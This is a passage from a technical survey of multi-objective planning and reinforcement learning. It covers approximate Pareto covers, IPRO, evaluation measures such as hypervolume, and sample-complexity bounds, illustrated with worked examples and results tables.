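Rounding to a fixed unit gives an additive guarantee. For a multiplicative one, the program can discard a vector x whenever it keeps a y with (1 + δ)y ≥ x in every component. If all rewards are non-negative, a later update preserves this relation, because

(1 + δ)(r + γy) ≥ r + γx

Averaging over next states preserves it too. But the program prunes again after the next update, and may then replace y with a slightly worse vector.

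Perny and Spanjaard (2008), in *Near Admissible Algorithms for Multiobjective Search*, give an example with routes and two costs. Two ways to reach junction A cost (2, 2) and (1.9, 2.1). With a tolerance of 10%, the program can discard the second. The road from A to the goal costs (1, 1), so the remaining route through A costs (3, 3) in total. Another route avoids A and costs (3.3, 2.9). This is within 10% of (3, 3) on both costs, so the program can discard (3, 3) as well. But the route it discarded first would have cost (2.9, 3.1), and 3.3 is almost 14% more than 2.9, which exceeds the tolerance.

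Since the tolerances multiply, a final tolerance of ε after T prunings requires each one to use a tolerance of at most

δ = (1 + ε)^(1/T) − 1

For ε = 0.1, the tolerance per step is about 0.48% with 20 steps and 0.095% with 100. With T steps, a logarithmic grid with the smaller ratio has T times as many intervals per objective. For the 20-decision chain with two objectives, the limit rises from 146 to 2,910 vectors per state, still far below the 1,048,576 on the front. The sets stay polynomial in size when the number of objectives is fixed.

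Errors can also build up within a single pruning. If y replaces x and then z replaces y, z may not cover x within a factor of 1 + δ. Marinescu et al. and Perny and Spanjaard avoid this by comparing the grid cells that contain the vectors instead of the vectors themselves. Since "at least as good a cell" is transitive, the last vector in a chain of replacements within one set still covers all the earlier ones within a factor of 1 + δ.

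### Pruning against finished routes

When actions are deterministic, a plan is a path through a network, and a program can search forward from the start. The standard method, A*, extends partial paths in order of their cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. With several objectives, it can discard a partial path if another path to the same node dominates it or if a complete path dominates its estimated total cost.

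Perny and Spanjaard relax these tests in two separate algorithms. Relaxing the comparison between partial paths requires the small per-step tolerance and a known limit on path length, but it gives an FPTAS. Relaxing the comparison with finished routes can use the full tolerance ε. If a finished route is within ε of the optimistic estimate for a partial path, it is also within ε of every completion of that path. The error cannot grow, because the algorithm never extends finished routes. *Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions* (2025) presents this relaxation as a general way to turn an exact search into an approximate one.

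The second algorithm has no polynomial time bound, but it was faster in practice. The table gives times in seconds for random knapsack problems with 80 items and two objectives, which the exact search solved in 458 seconds.

| Tolerance ε | Relaxing the test between partial paths | Relaxing the test against finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 226.5 | 110.4 |
| 0.01 | 97.3 | 35.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
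| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Perny and Spanjaard also built harder knapsack problems by doubling the profits from item to item, as in the decision chain. With 20 items, the exact search took 712 seconds and found about 200,000 trade-offs. Both approximate searches took less than a second, and at a tolerance of 1% the cover had 11 members. On networks with 1,000 junctions and ten objectives, the exact search took more than an hour, while a search with a 10% tolerance took about half a second.

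Using the full tolerance in both tests would break the guarantee. So when the program relaxes the first test, it can relax the second only by the share of the tolerance allotted to the remaining steps.

### Decisions with chance events

Influence diagrams include chance events, so a plan is no longer a single path. Marinescu and colleagues solve these diagrams by eliminating one variable at a time. They average over the outcomes of a chance variable and choose among the options of a decision variable. The program prunes the set of vectors that each elimination produces. With t variables there are t prunings, so each pruning gets a tolerance of (1 + ε)^(1/t) − 1.

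They tested this on random diagrams, 20 of each size, with a limit of 20 minutes. The table shows how many the program solved.

| Chance variables | Decisions | Objectives | Exact | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 55 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 17 | 19 |
| 55 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
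| 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the diagrams with 55 chance variables and two objectives, the exact sets averaged 8,227 vectors, compared with 80 at ε = 0.1 and 10 at ε = 0.3. The true reduction is probably larger, because the exact average includes only the five diagrams that the exact method could solve.

A very small tolerance can work less well than none. With 15 chance variables and three objectives, the program solved fewer diagrams at ε = 0.01 than with no approximation. Splitting a 1% tolerance over 20 variables allows only 0.05% per pruning, which removes few vectors. The printed pruning routine also adds a vector whenever its grid cell is empty, even if a better cell is occupied. It can therefore keep dominated vectors that the exact method would discard, which may explain the result. Checking for dominated cells first would fix this without loosening the guarantee.

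### Keeping a record of the error

Dividing the tolerance equally among the steps leaves much of it unused when most prunings cause little error. Newer search programs instead store a bound on what they have discarded. *Approximate bi-criteria search by efficient representation of subsets of the Pareto-optimal frontier* (2020) introduced this idea for two objectives. *Approximate multi-objective search* (2026), by Zhang, Salzman and colleagues, applies it to any number of objectives in the A*pex algorithm.

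A*pex groups partial routes that reach the same junction at similar costs. For each group, it keeps one representative route and an "apex", a vector of the lowest cost on each objective among all routes in the group. It merges two groups only if the estimated total cost of the merged group's representative is within a factor of 1 + ε of the apex's on every objective. No route in the group is better than the apex on any objective, so the representative covers the whole group within ε, no matter how many mergers came before.

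In the route example, the program can merge (2, 2) and (1.9, 2.1) at junction A and keep (2, 2) as the representative, with an apex of (1.9, 2). At the goal, the representative costs (3, 3) and the apex is (2.9, 3). Merging this pair with the route that costs (3.3, 2.9) lowers the apex to (2.9, 2.9), so at a tolerance of 10% neither of the representative's costs may exceed 3.19. The route costing (3.3, 2.9) fails this test, but (3, 3) passes and covers all three routes.

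Zhang and colleagues report that A*pex can be orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier algorithms on road networks. They also give a version that quickly finds a rough cover and refines it until it has the full front, which is useful when the planning time isn't known in advance.

*Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends A*pex to problems in which some objectives take priority, such as avoiding collisions over saving time. The program was more than 100 times faster than exact methods in some tests, but its guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary cover, because a route within the tolerance on a high-priority objective can be arbitrarily bad on the objectives below it. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, a route with costs of (1, 1,000,000) counts as an acceptable substitute for one with costs of (1.001, 1)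 if the first objective has priority. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered a stricter definition that rules this out, but it lacks a form of transitivity that they need to prove that pruning is safe.

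## Can reinforcement learning find a cover without a model of the environment?

The methods so far need the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. A reinforcement learning program has neither, and learns by trying actions in the real environment or a simulator. It can still find a cover in principle, because a search over trade-offs only needs a way to find one good policy in a chosen region, and learning can provide one. The cover is guaranteed only if every learning run reaches the optimum, which deep learning does not ensure. On small benchmarks, the learned sets are often close to the best known front, but no theorem bounds the gap.

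### Searching box by box

IPRO, the algorithm from *Divide and Conquer*, is short for Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation. It keeps track of where undiscovered points on the front could still be, and repeatedly sends a query to a "Pareto oracle". The query is a point called the referent. The oracle has to return a Pareto-optimal policy that is better than the referent on every objective, or report that there is none. IPRO proceeds as follows:

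1. Maximise each objective separately. The best values form the ideal point, which is the upper corner of a box around the front. Minimising each objective gives the lower corner.
2. Choose a lower corner of the unexplored region as the referent and query the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns a policy with value v, discard everything that v dominates. Also discard everything better than v on all objectives, because no policy can achieve it.
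4. If the oracle finds nothing, discard everything that is better than the referent on all objectives.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining region is small enough.

The lower corner can be a rough estimate, since a larger box only means more searching. This helps in route planning, where finding the exact corner can be NP-hard (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*).

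In the three-decision chain, the first step finds (8, 1) and (1, 8), so the ideal point is (8, 8). Any other point on the front must be better than 1 on both objectives, which leaves the box from (1, 1) to (8, 8). Suppose the oracle returns the policy whose smaller gain over the referent is largest. From (1, 1), the policies with values (4, 5) and (5, 4) tie, and we assume the oracle returns (4, 5). This rules out everything below or above (4, 5), so two smaller boxes remain. IPRO next queries the oracle from (4, 1), the lower corner of the larger box, and gets (6, 3).

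| Query | Answer | Remaining boxes | Certified error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | (1, 1) to (8, 8) | 7 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (1, 5) to (4, 8); (4, 1) to (8, 5) | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | (6, 3) | (1, 5) to (4, 8); (4, 3) to (6, 5); (6, 1) to (8, 3) | 3 | 1 |

Once IPRO has found both (4, 5) and (5, 4), it queries the oracle on the box between them, which runs from (4, 4) to (5, 5). No deterministic policy is better than 4 on both objectives, so the oracle reports failure and IPRO removes the box.

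With two objectives, the unexplored region is always a row of separate boxes, but with three or more, the boxes overlap and one new policy can lie above several lower corners, so updating the boxes takes more work.

### The certified error and the number of queries

The certified error in the table comes from the upper corners of the remaining boxes. If U is the set of these corners and Y is the set of value vectors found so far, it is

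max over u in U of min over y in Y of maxᵢ |uᵢ − yᵢ|

With an exact oracle, every undiscovered point x on the front lies below some upper corner u. If a known point y is within ε of u, then y + ε ≥ u ≥ x, so y covers x within ε. After the second query, the known points cover the chain within 1, but IPRO can only certify a cover within 3 because it has not yet ruled out better points in the remaining boxes.

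*Divide and Conquer* states this bound for the two-sided distance, but that claim is too strong. Suppose the front consists of (0, 100), (0.5, 50) and (1, 0). The first step finds the two end points, and the upper corner (1, 100) is only 1 away from (0, 100). At a tolerance of 1, IPRO therefore stops immediately, although (0.5, 50) differs from both end points by 50 on the second objective. The two end points are still an additive cover with tolerance 1.

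The number of queries has an upper limit. Let kⱼ be the width of the box on objective j divided by the tolerance, rounded up. IPRO then needs at most

k₁k₂⋯k_d − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)⋯(k_d − 1)

queries. To prove this, divide the box into cells whose sides equal the tolerance. In the worst case, every query finds a point in a new cell, and no occupied cell is higher than another on all objectives. Moving each occupied cell diagonally upwards until it reaches the top of the box on some objective never makes two cells coincide. There are therefore at most as many occupied cells as there are cells on the top faces, and the formula counts those.

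With ten cells per axis, the limit is 100 − 81 = 19 queries for two objectives, 1,000 − 729 = 271 for three and 3,439 for four. Each query can require training a policy, so four objectives may require training thousands of policies at this tolerance.

For the chain at a tolerance of 1, the limit is 49 − 36 = 13, but IPRO makes only six queries. It returns all eight points, although three would cover the front. IPRO is not designed to keep the list short, so a planner may want to shorten it afterwards.

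### How to build an oracle

One way to build an oracle is to maximise an achievement scalarising function, which scores a value vector v by how far it exceeds the referent r. *Divide and Conquer* uses the augmented Chebyshev function:

s(v) = minⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ)

The weights λⱼ put the objectives on a common scale. With ρ = 0, only the smallest gain counts, so the score is positive exactly when v is better than r on every objective. The sign of the best score therefore shows whether any policy improves on r in every objective. Unlike a weighted sum, this function can single out (4, 5) in the chain, or a point in a dent in the front.

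Its weakness is that it ignores every gain except the smallest. From the referent (0, 0), the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2) both score 1, so the oracle could return the dominated one. A positive ρ breaks the tie in favour of (1, 2), but it can also favour vectors that fall below the referent on some objective. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the vector (5, 5) scores 6, while (−1, 100) scores 8.9 despite being worse than the referent on the first objective. Raising the referent by a large enough tolerance excludes such vectors, but the oracle may then miss policies that exceed the original referent by less than this tolerance.

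The other way is to solve a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise V₁(π) + … + V_d(π), subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ rᵢ + τ for every i

The solution is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would also meet the constraints and have a larger sum. This oracle allows any positive tolerance τ.

For randomised policies and a known finite model, the oracle's problem is again a linear program, so IPRO also runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of objectives. Reinforcement learning algorithms exist for constrained problems without a model, and some have convergence guarantees. The Chebyshev score is also a concave function of the visit counts, so convex optimisation methods can be used to find randomised policies. For deterministic policies, an exact oracle would have to solve an NP-hard problem.

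The oracle can be a search algorithm that does no learning. Speziali and colleagues use one on a street map of Amsterdam to plan routes for people with limited mobility. On one trip with seven Pareto-optimal routes, the search took 4.7 seconds per route on average, while computing the whole front took 70 seconds.

### Where the guarantee ends

For deterministic policies with memory, *Divide and Conquer* replaces the exact oracle with three standard deep-learning methods. DQN trains a neural network to predict the total reward that follows each action. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, in small steps that should raise its score. All three receive the rewards collected so far as an input, which gives the policy its memory. The networks also take the referent as an input, so what they learn from one query can help with the next.

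None of these is an exact oracle. Training can stop at a policy that small changes do not improve, even if a very different one would be better. A2C and PPO learn randomised policies. The experimenters make these policies deterministic by always taking the most likely action, which can change the policies' value.

The DQN version also optimises a slightly different quantity, because it uses the rewards observed in the current run when it should maximise the score of the expected totals. Suppose a coin toss gives the controller (4, 0) or (0, 4), after which it can add (1.5, 1.5), (2, 0) or (0, 2), and the score is the smaller of the two totals. The DQN rule adds 2 to the smaller total, so the controller ends with (4, 2) or (2, 4), which averages (3, 3). Always adding (1.5, 1.5) would average (3.5, 3.5).

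An oracle's mistake can invalidate the certificate. If the oracle returns a dominated policy, IPRO discards the region above it, which contains at least one achievable point. If the oracle wrongly reports failure, IPRO closes a box that still contains part of the front. On the chain, a wrong failure on the first query would close the only box. IPRO would then stop with two policies and a certified error of zero, although (4, 5) is 3 away from the nearer policy.

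IPRO backtracks when it detects an error. If a new policy is better on every objective than an earlier answer, or than a referent for which the oracle reported failure, the earlier result was wrong. IPRO returns to that query, substitutes the new policy and replays the later results. But it does not search regions it has closed, so it detects an error there only if another query returns a policy from that region. In the chain example there are no more queries, so the error would remain.

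### Measuring a learned set

Without a reliable certificate, researchers judge a learned set by measurements. The one closest to the definition of a cover is the additive epsilon-indicator, which is the smallest tolerance at which the set Y is an additive cover of the front:

max over x on the front of min over y in Y of maxᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

Another common measure is hypervolume, the volume of the region between a fixed reference point and the set, made up of every point that some member of the set matches or beats. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true front. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for the typical reason that the true front is usually intractable.

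A set of policies can have a high hypervolume and still leave a large gap in its coverage of the front. Suppose the front has just two points, (2, 100) and (100, 50). Its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 5,100. The point (100, 50) alone has a hypervolume of 5,000, or 98% of the total, but it gives someone who cares only about the second objective half of what is achievable. A set of two slightly inferior policies, worth (1, 95) and (90, 45), has only 80% of the full hypervolume, but it covers the front with a tolerance of 10, while the single point needs 50.

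The ranking also depends on the reference point. If we measure from (−100, 0) instead, the single point has 66% of the full hypervolume and the two inferior policies have 90%. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective learning, fixes the reference point at the origin for all its problems. A fixed point makes scores comparable between methods but does not make gaps easier to see.

Maximum utility loss, described earlier, is the largest loss to any of a set of simulated users. It can reveal a gap if some simulated user wants a policy from the missing region. Two other measures are common:

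- Expected utility is the average score over randomly drawn weights, when each weight vector gets the policy meant for it.
- Sparsity is usually based on the distance between neighbouring points, and lower is supposed to be better.

The table shows four of the measures for sets from the three-decision chain. Hypervolume is measured from (0, 0), expected utility uses the best member of the set for each weight in a uniform range, and sparsity is the average distance between neighbours.

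| Set | Epsilon-indicator | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight points | 0 | 36 | 6.25 | 1.4 |
| (1, 8), (8, 1) | 3 | 15 | 6.25 | 9.9 |
| (4, 5), (5, 4) | 3 | 24 | 4.75 | 1.4 |
| (2, 7), (5, 4), (7, 2) | 1 | 30 | 5.75 | 3.5 |

The two extreme policies have the same expected utility as the whole front, because they form a convex coverage set. The two middle policies have the same sparsity as the whole front, because sparsity ignores how far a set extends. Of the three short lists, the three-point set is the best cover, but it comes second on both measures.

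### When nobody knows the true front

The epsilon-indicator and maximum utility loss compare the learned set with the true front. *Divide and Conquer* replaces the true front with the best points from all runs of all the algorithms it tests. If the values of these points are accurate, the measured epsilon-indicator is a lower bound on the true one, because every reference point lies on or below the true front and covering the true front therefore takes at least as large a tolerance. A region of the front that every algorithm missed does not count against any of them.

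Noise can cause the opposite error. If experimenters estimate a policy's value from a limited number of random episodes, some policies will look better than they are, and taking the best points from many runs favours those overestimates.

A stronger test uses a problem small enough for exact planning, so the experimenters can compute the true front from the model while the learning program gets only the simulator. For somewhat larger problems with a known model, a linear program over randomised policies gives an outer limit on what deterministic policies can achieve. The distance from the learned set to that limit is a valid upper bound on the error, though it may be much too high. Without a model or an exact oracle, learning runs provide no upper bound, because failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists.

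### IPRO on three benchmarks

The experiments in *Divide and Conquer* compare IPRO with three other learning methods. Two, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, look for policies that are optimal for weighted sums. Envelope Q-learning stores a predicted value vector for each state, action and weight vector. When it updates the prediction for one weight vector, it can use the best prediction made for any other (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025, *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). The third, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), trains a network to choose actions that lead to a requested total, and is meant for environments without randomness.

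The benchmarks are:

- Deep Sea Treasure, with two objectives and a front that has dents, which weighted sums miss.
- Minecart, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel. It involves chance, and its designers intended its front to have no dents.
- MO-Reacher, with four objectives. The aim is to get close to each of four balls arranged in a circle. It has no randomness, and its front has few dents.

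Each method ran five times on each benchmark. The table shows the average tolerance needed to cover the reference front, where lower is better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

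IPRO did well on Deep Sea Treasure, where the methods based on weighted sums could not find the whole front. PCN did equally well there and usually needed fewer samples, because it learns many policies at once while IPRO learns one per query.

On Minecart, IPRO did worse than both methods based on weighted sums, and its DQN version did worst of all. But with A2C or PPO, IPRO had the lowest maximum utility loss, so the ranking depends on the measure.

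The Minecart scores are also hard to interpret because the objectives have different units. The experimenters gave IPRO a box that is 2.5 wide for each ore and 200 wide for fuel. A tolerance of 0.42 is therefore 17% of the range for ore but 0.2% for fuel, and it is impossible to tell from one number which objective determined it.

On MO-Reacher, IPRO with A2C was clearly the best, while IPRO with DQN needed more than five times its tolerance. IPRO's success therefore depends mostly on the learner used as the oracle.

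The experimenters supplied IPRO's starting boxes, which made its task easier. *Divide and Conquer* argues that ordinary reinforcement learning could find these boxes, but that would take additional samples. The learning curves also leave out IPRO's pretraining on random referents, so they understate how much experience it used.

None of these runs would have had a valid certificate even with perfect learning. When ρ is positive, the theory requires a tolerance large enough to keep the oracle's answers above the referent. The experiments used a positive ρ but set the tolerance to 0 on Deep Sea Treasure and 10⁻¹⁵ on the other two environments.

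### One policy for every preference

Many recent methods train a single network that takes the user's weights on the objectives as an input. The network is trained on many weight vectors, so a user can later enter any weights and get a policy without further training. To obtain a list of policies, an engineer runs the network with a range of weights and records the values each policy achieves.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) gives the theoretical result closest to a coverage guarantee. With weighted sums, a tiny change in the weights can make the best policy jump from one corner of the front to another. The paper instead minimizes a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function, which is a policy's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

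The ordinary, unsmoothed function already shows the advantage on the chain with randomised policies. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, and (8, 8) as the ideal point, the two weighted shortfalls w₁(8 − V₁) and w₂(8 − V₂) are equal at the optimum. Since V₁ + V₂ = 9, the chosen policy is worth

(1 + 7w₁, 1 + 7w₂)

Shifting weight from one objective to the other in equal steps therefore moves the policy along the front in equal steps. Eleven evenly spaced weight vectors, including the two that put all the weight on one objective, give points whose neighbors differ by 0.7 on each objective. These points form an additive cover with tolerance 0.35.

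Kubo and colleagues prove for the smooth version that each vector of positive weights selects exactly one point on the front, and that every point on the front is selected by some such vector. They also prove that the selected point changes at a limited rate as the weights change, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. Trying enough weight vectors therefore yields a cover with any desired tolerance. The theorem does not give the number needed for a particular problem, because that number depends on the rate of change. It also applies only to finite models with randomised policies, and Kubo and colleagues give no theoretical analysis for neural networks.

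In experiments on eight tasks with discrete actions, the network had the best average rank of six methods on hypervolume (1.75, against 3.00 for the next best). It also ranked first on expected utility, but its lead was small compared with the uncertainty (3.12 against 3.38, each plus or minus about 0.5). A method that trains separate policies was best on sparsity. These ranks do not measure how much of any front the network missed.

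Other 2026 work on single networks uses similar measures. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* evaluates fronts by hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility. *MOCHA*, which uses one network to generate the weights of others, aims for high hypervolume and low spacing. *One Policy, Many Styles* trains a humanoid robot and tests it with 50 random preferences. It estimates hypervolume by drawing 200,000 random points from a box and computing the share that the achieved values match or beat. The sampling error can be about 0.1% of the box's volume, so the estimate may not reveal a thin missing region.

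*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies the idea to language models by writing the preference into the prompt. Its shared model achieved a front comparable to that of models trained separately for each preference. This is evidence that one network can represent many trade-offs, but none of the measures above bounds a cover's tolerance.

### When the network ignores the request

A network that accepts every preference may still perform well on only a few of them. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that hindsight relabeling often causes this. This training technique is meant to get more use out of each episode. After the episode ends, it replaces the requested preference with the trade-off the policy actually achieved, then trains on the episode as if that had been the request.

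Suppose a one-legged robot must trade off speed against energy use but falls over after a few dozen steps. The short shuffle before the fall is little evidence of the best trade-off, but the program now treats it as what the user wanted. After many such episodes, the network has been trained on only a narrow range of preferences.

Bonin and colleagues tested the technique with four algorithms on nine control tasks. It reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations and improved it in one. They also measured the share of weight vectors for which the policy achieved less than 90% of the utility available without the technique. This share, which they call "abandoned preference mass", averaged 69% in the 19 combinations where expected utility fell.

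The effective number of different trade-offs was a much weaker signal, falling only from 2.6 to 1.9 on average. In one badly harmed case, the policies remained as varied as before but were worse for every preference, so a diverse list of policies can still be a poor cover.

The fix was to train the program on a mixture of three quarters requested preference and one quarter achieved preference, rather than replace the requested preference entirely. This brought 16 of the 19 harmed cases back to normal and cut the abandoned share to 6%. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of a program, but it cannot detect preferences that both versions handle badly. It also considers only weighted sums, so it would miss a non-convex region of the front.

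### Extracting a front after training

Sometimes a second objective becomes important only after training, for example when an engineer sees that a fast robot is unstable. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, reuse policies that were each trained for one objective, along with the recorded experience and the networks that predict future reward. Their method, MAPEX, repeats these steps:

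1. Pick two neighbouring policies on the current front, favouring pairs with a large gap between them.
2. Find the midpoint of their values and set the weights in proportion to it. For (4, 5) and (8, 1), the midpoint is (6, 3), so the first objective gets twice the weight of the second.
3. Mix the recorded experience in the same proportions.
4. Train a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more influence to those that the prediction networks rate highly under these weights.

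Training the new policies requires no further interaction with the environment. On one hopping task, MAPEX needed about 100 samples to reach the hypervolume that MOPDERL, an established method, reached with about 100,000. That is 0.1% of the samples, not the 0.001% given in the paper's abstract.

The resulting fronts compared less favorably with those of other methods when every method had the same total budget, including the original training. Across five robot-control tasks with two objectives, MAPEX never had the highest hypervolume and always had the worst sparsity. On the walking task, its hypervolume was less than half that of the best method. MAPEX is therefore most attractive when the original training has already been done.

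There is no bound on the gaps that MAPEX leaves. Thakar and colleagues note that it cannot discover behaviour absent from the recorded experience, and that it assumes good compromises lie between the existing policies. If one policy makes a robot walk and another makes it crawl, imitating a mixture of the two may produce a robot that does neither well.

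## How much data does it take to learn a cover?

The limit on IPRO's queries is a limit on training runs, and no theorem bounds how much experience a deep network needs in each run. For finite models, researchers can count observations instead of training runs. They assume that the learner knows the states, the actions and the rewards for each objective, but not the transition probabilities. The learner collects data once and must then be able to produce a near-optimal policy for any preference a user names.

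*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that when preferences are weighted sums, a learner with a simulator needs an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives.

### Simulators and episodes

A learner with a simulator can choose any state and action, and the simulator draws a next state from the true transition probabilities. Researchers measure the data used by counting these draws, called queries. Without a simulator, the learner has to play whole episodes, so researchers count episodes instead. The learner can then observe a remote state only after finding a way to reach it.

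Learning a near-optimal policy for one reward takes about SAH³/ε² queries in the first case and SAH³/ε² episodes in the second, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the allowed loss, and H is the episode length or, for a discounted process, 1/(1 − γ). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses the episodic figure as the baseline for other results.

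An episode contains H observations, so it provides more data than a query. But most episodic results also allow the transition probabilities to change from step to step, which gives the learner H times as many distributions to estimate. If we account for both differences, each kind of learner needs about H³/ε² observations per distribution.

The exponent of H depends on how errors add up. The value of the next state can vary by up to H, so after n queries the estimated average is off by about H/√n. Over H steps this error could grow to H²/√n, and keeping it below ε would take H⁴/ε² queries. But the total reward is at most H, so its variance over a run is at most about H². The errors therefore cannot be large at every step, which saves a factor of H and leaves H³/ε².

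### Serving every weighted sum

For all weighted sums of m objectives, Wang proves that the number of simulator queries needed is

SAH³/ε² × min(S, log(em))

up to logarithmic factors in S, A, H and 1/ε. Some learner always succeeds with about this many queries, and no learner can succeed on every model with far fewer. Here e is 2.718…, so log(em) is 1 plus the natural logarithm of m. It equals 1.7 for two objectives, 7.9 for 1,000 and 14.8 for a million. Going from two objectives to 1,000 therefore multiplies this factor by less than five, and the factor can never exceed the number of states.

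The theorem assumes that:

- every reward is between 0 and 1
- the model has at least three states and two actions
- H is at least 2
- ε is at most H/4096
- the learner succeeds with probability at least 3/4

No policy can earn more than H in total, so the fourth condition requires ε to be below 0.025% of the possible range. Only the lower bound needs this condition. The learner's guarantee holds for any ε up to H.

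The guarantee holds for all preferences and starting states at once, so it remains valid even if a user looks at the data before choosing the weights. The learner returns a rule that maps any weights to a policy. If policies may randomise, mixtures of these policies form an additive ε-cover, by the same minimax argument as for known models.

Learning a good policy for each objective alone isn't enough to cover the Pareto front. In an example from Wang's paper, a single state has three actions with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Each of the first two actions is best for one objective. With equal weights, those two actions and any random mix of them score 0.5, while the third action scores 0.6. A learner that kept only the first two policies would lose 0.1 at every step under those weights.

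### Why extra objectives cost so little

One could lay a fine grid over the weights and learn a policy for every grid point. The grid has roughly (H/ε)^(m−1) points. Guaranteeing many policies at once multiplies the data by about the logarithm of their number, so this approach needs data proportional to m. Wang gets a smaller bound by approximating the rewards instead of the weights:

1. **Cover the mixed rewards.** Take any weighted sum and draw k objectives at random, using the weights as probabilities. If k is at least log(4SA)/(2η²), the plain average of the k rewards has at least an even chance of being within η of the weighted sum for every state and action. So some average of k rewards must be that close. There are at most m^k such averages, and the logarithm of that number is k log m.
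2. **Repeat at finer resolutions.** Set η to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to at most ε/(16H). The optimal value for any reward is then the sum of the changes from each level to the next.
3. **Bound the change between levels.** Neighbouring levels differ by at most 3η in reward, so the random variation in the change, added up over a run, is only about H^(3/2) η. The number of possible changes has a logarithm proportional to log(m)/η². With n queries per state and action, the estimation error is about H^(3/2) η × √(log(m)/η²)/√n, and η cancels.
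4. **Add up the levels.** Each level contributes an error of about H^(3/2) √(log(m)/n), and there are only about log₂(16H/ε) levels. The total is below ε once n is about H³ log(m)/ε², times some logarithmic factors.

Using only the finest cover would require k to be proportional to H²/ε² and multiply the data by that amount. Using several levels avoids this because finer covers have more members but smaller changes to estimate. The third step is the hardest because the best policy for a reward may not be the best for its approximation. Wang shows that an inequality in one direction is enough.

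The learner queries every state-action pair equally often and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. When a user gives it weights, it replaces the weighted reward with a nearby average and finds the best policy in the estimated model.

A second procedure skips the rounding and plans for the user's reward directly. It works for every reward between 0 and 1 and any number of objectives. The S in the formula comes from a grid over all possible value functions. Each value function is a list of S numbers, so the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to S. The learner uses whichever procedure needs fewer queries.

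### Why the learner cannot do much better

For the lower bound, Wang constructs models that a learner cannot tell apart without this much data. In each decision state, every action leaves the agent where it is with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise moves it to one of q final states. The actions come in pairs. When the agent moves, one action in each pair makes all the final states equally likely, and the other makes an unknown half of them more likely, by a proportion of order ε/H.

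Each subset of the q final states has its own objective, which gives a reward of 1 per step in those states, for a total of 2^q objectives. A few more objectives let a user's weights single out one pair of actions. To serve every preference, a learner must determine which action in the pair is more likely to reach any given subset. Its answers reveal which final states the second action makes more likely, which is an amount of information proportional to q for each pair.

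Only one query in H shows an exit, and the information from each exit is of order (ε/H)². The learner therefore needs about qH³/ε² queries for each pair in each decision state. With m objectives, q can be about log₂ m if there are enough states. The bound also applies to learners that choose queries adaptively and return policies with memory or randomisation.

### Growth rates and actual numbers

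The theorem describes how the data requirement grows, but its constants are far too large for an engineer to use it to decide how much data to collect. For a model with 100 states, five actions, two objectives, γ = 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 (10% of H), SAH³/ε² is 500,000. With the constants printed in the proofs, direct planning needs about 9.5 trillion queries, and the rounding procedure about 280 times as many. With the other settings unchanged, rounding needs fewer queries than direct planning only if the model has more than about 40,000 states.

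These amounts of data are sufficient, but much less may be enough in practice. The two procedures also have very different constants, so the one with the smaller growth rate is not necessarily better for a small model.

### Earlier bounds

Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, gave a bound of about mSAH³/ε² simulator queries. They concluded that learning with m objectives is about as complex as m separate learning problems. Wang's theorem shows that learning with m objectives can take much less data. The two results bound slightly different quantities, the error in the estimated values for Zhou and colleagues and the loss of the policies in the true model for Wang.

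Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study learners that play episodes before they know the weights. Their algorithm explores without using the objectives, and it receives a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried in a state. It then uses the data to plan for any weights. For small ε, the algorithm needs about min(m, S) × SAH³/ε² episodes.

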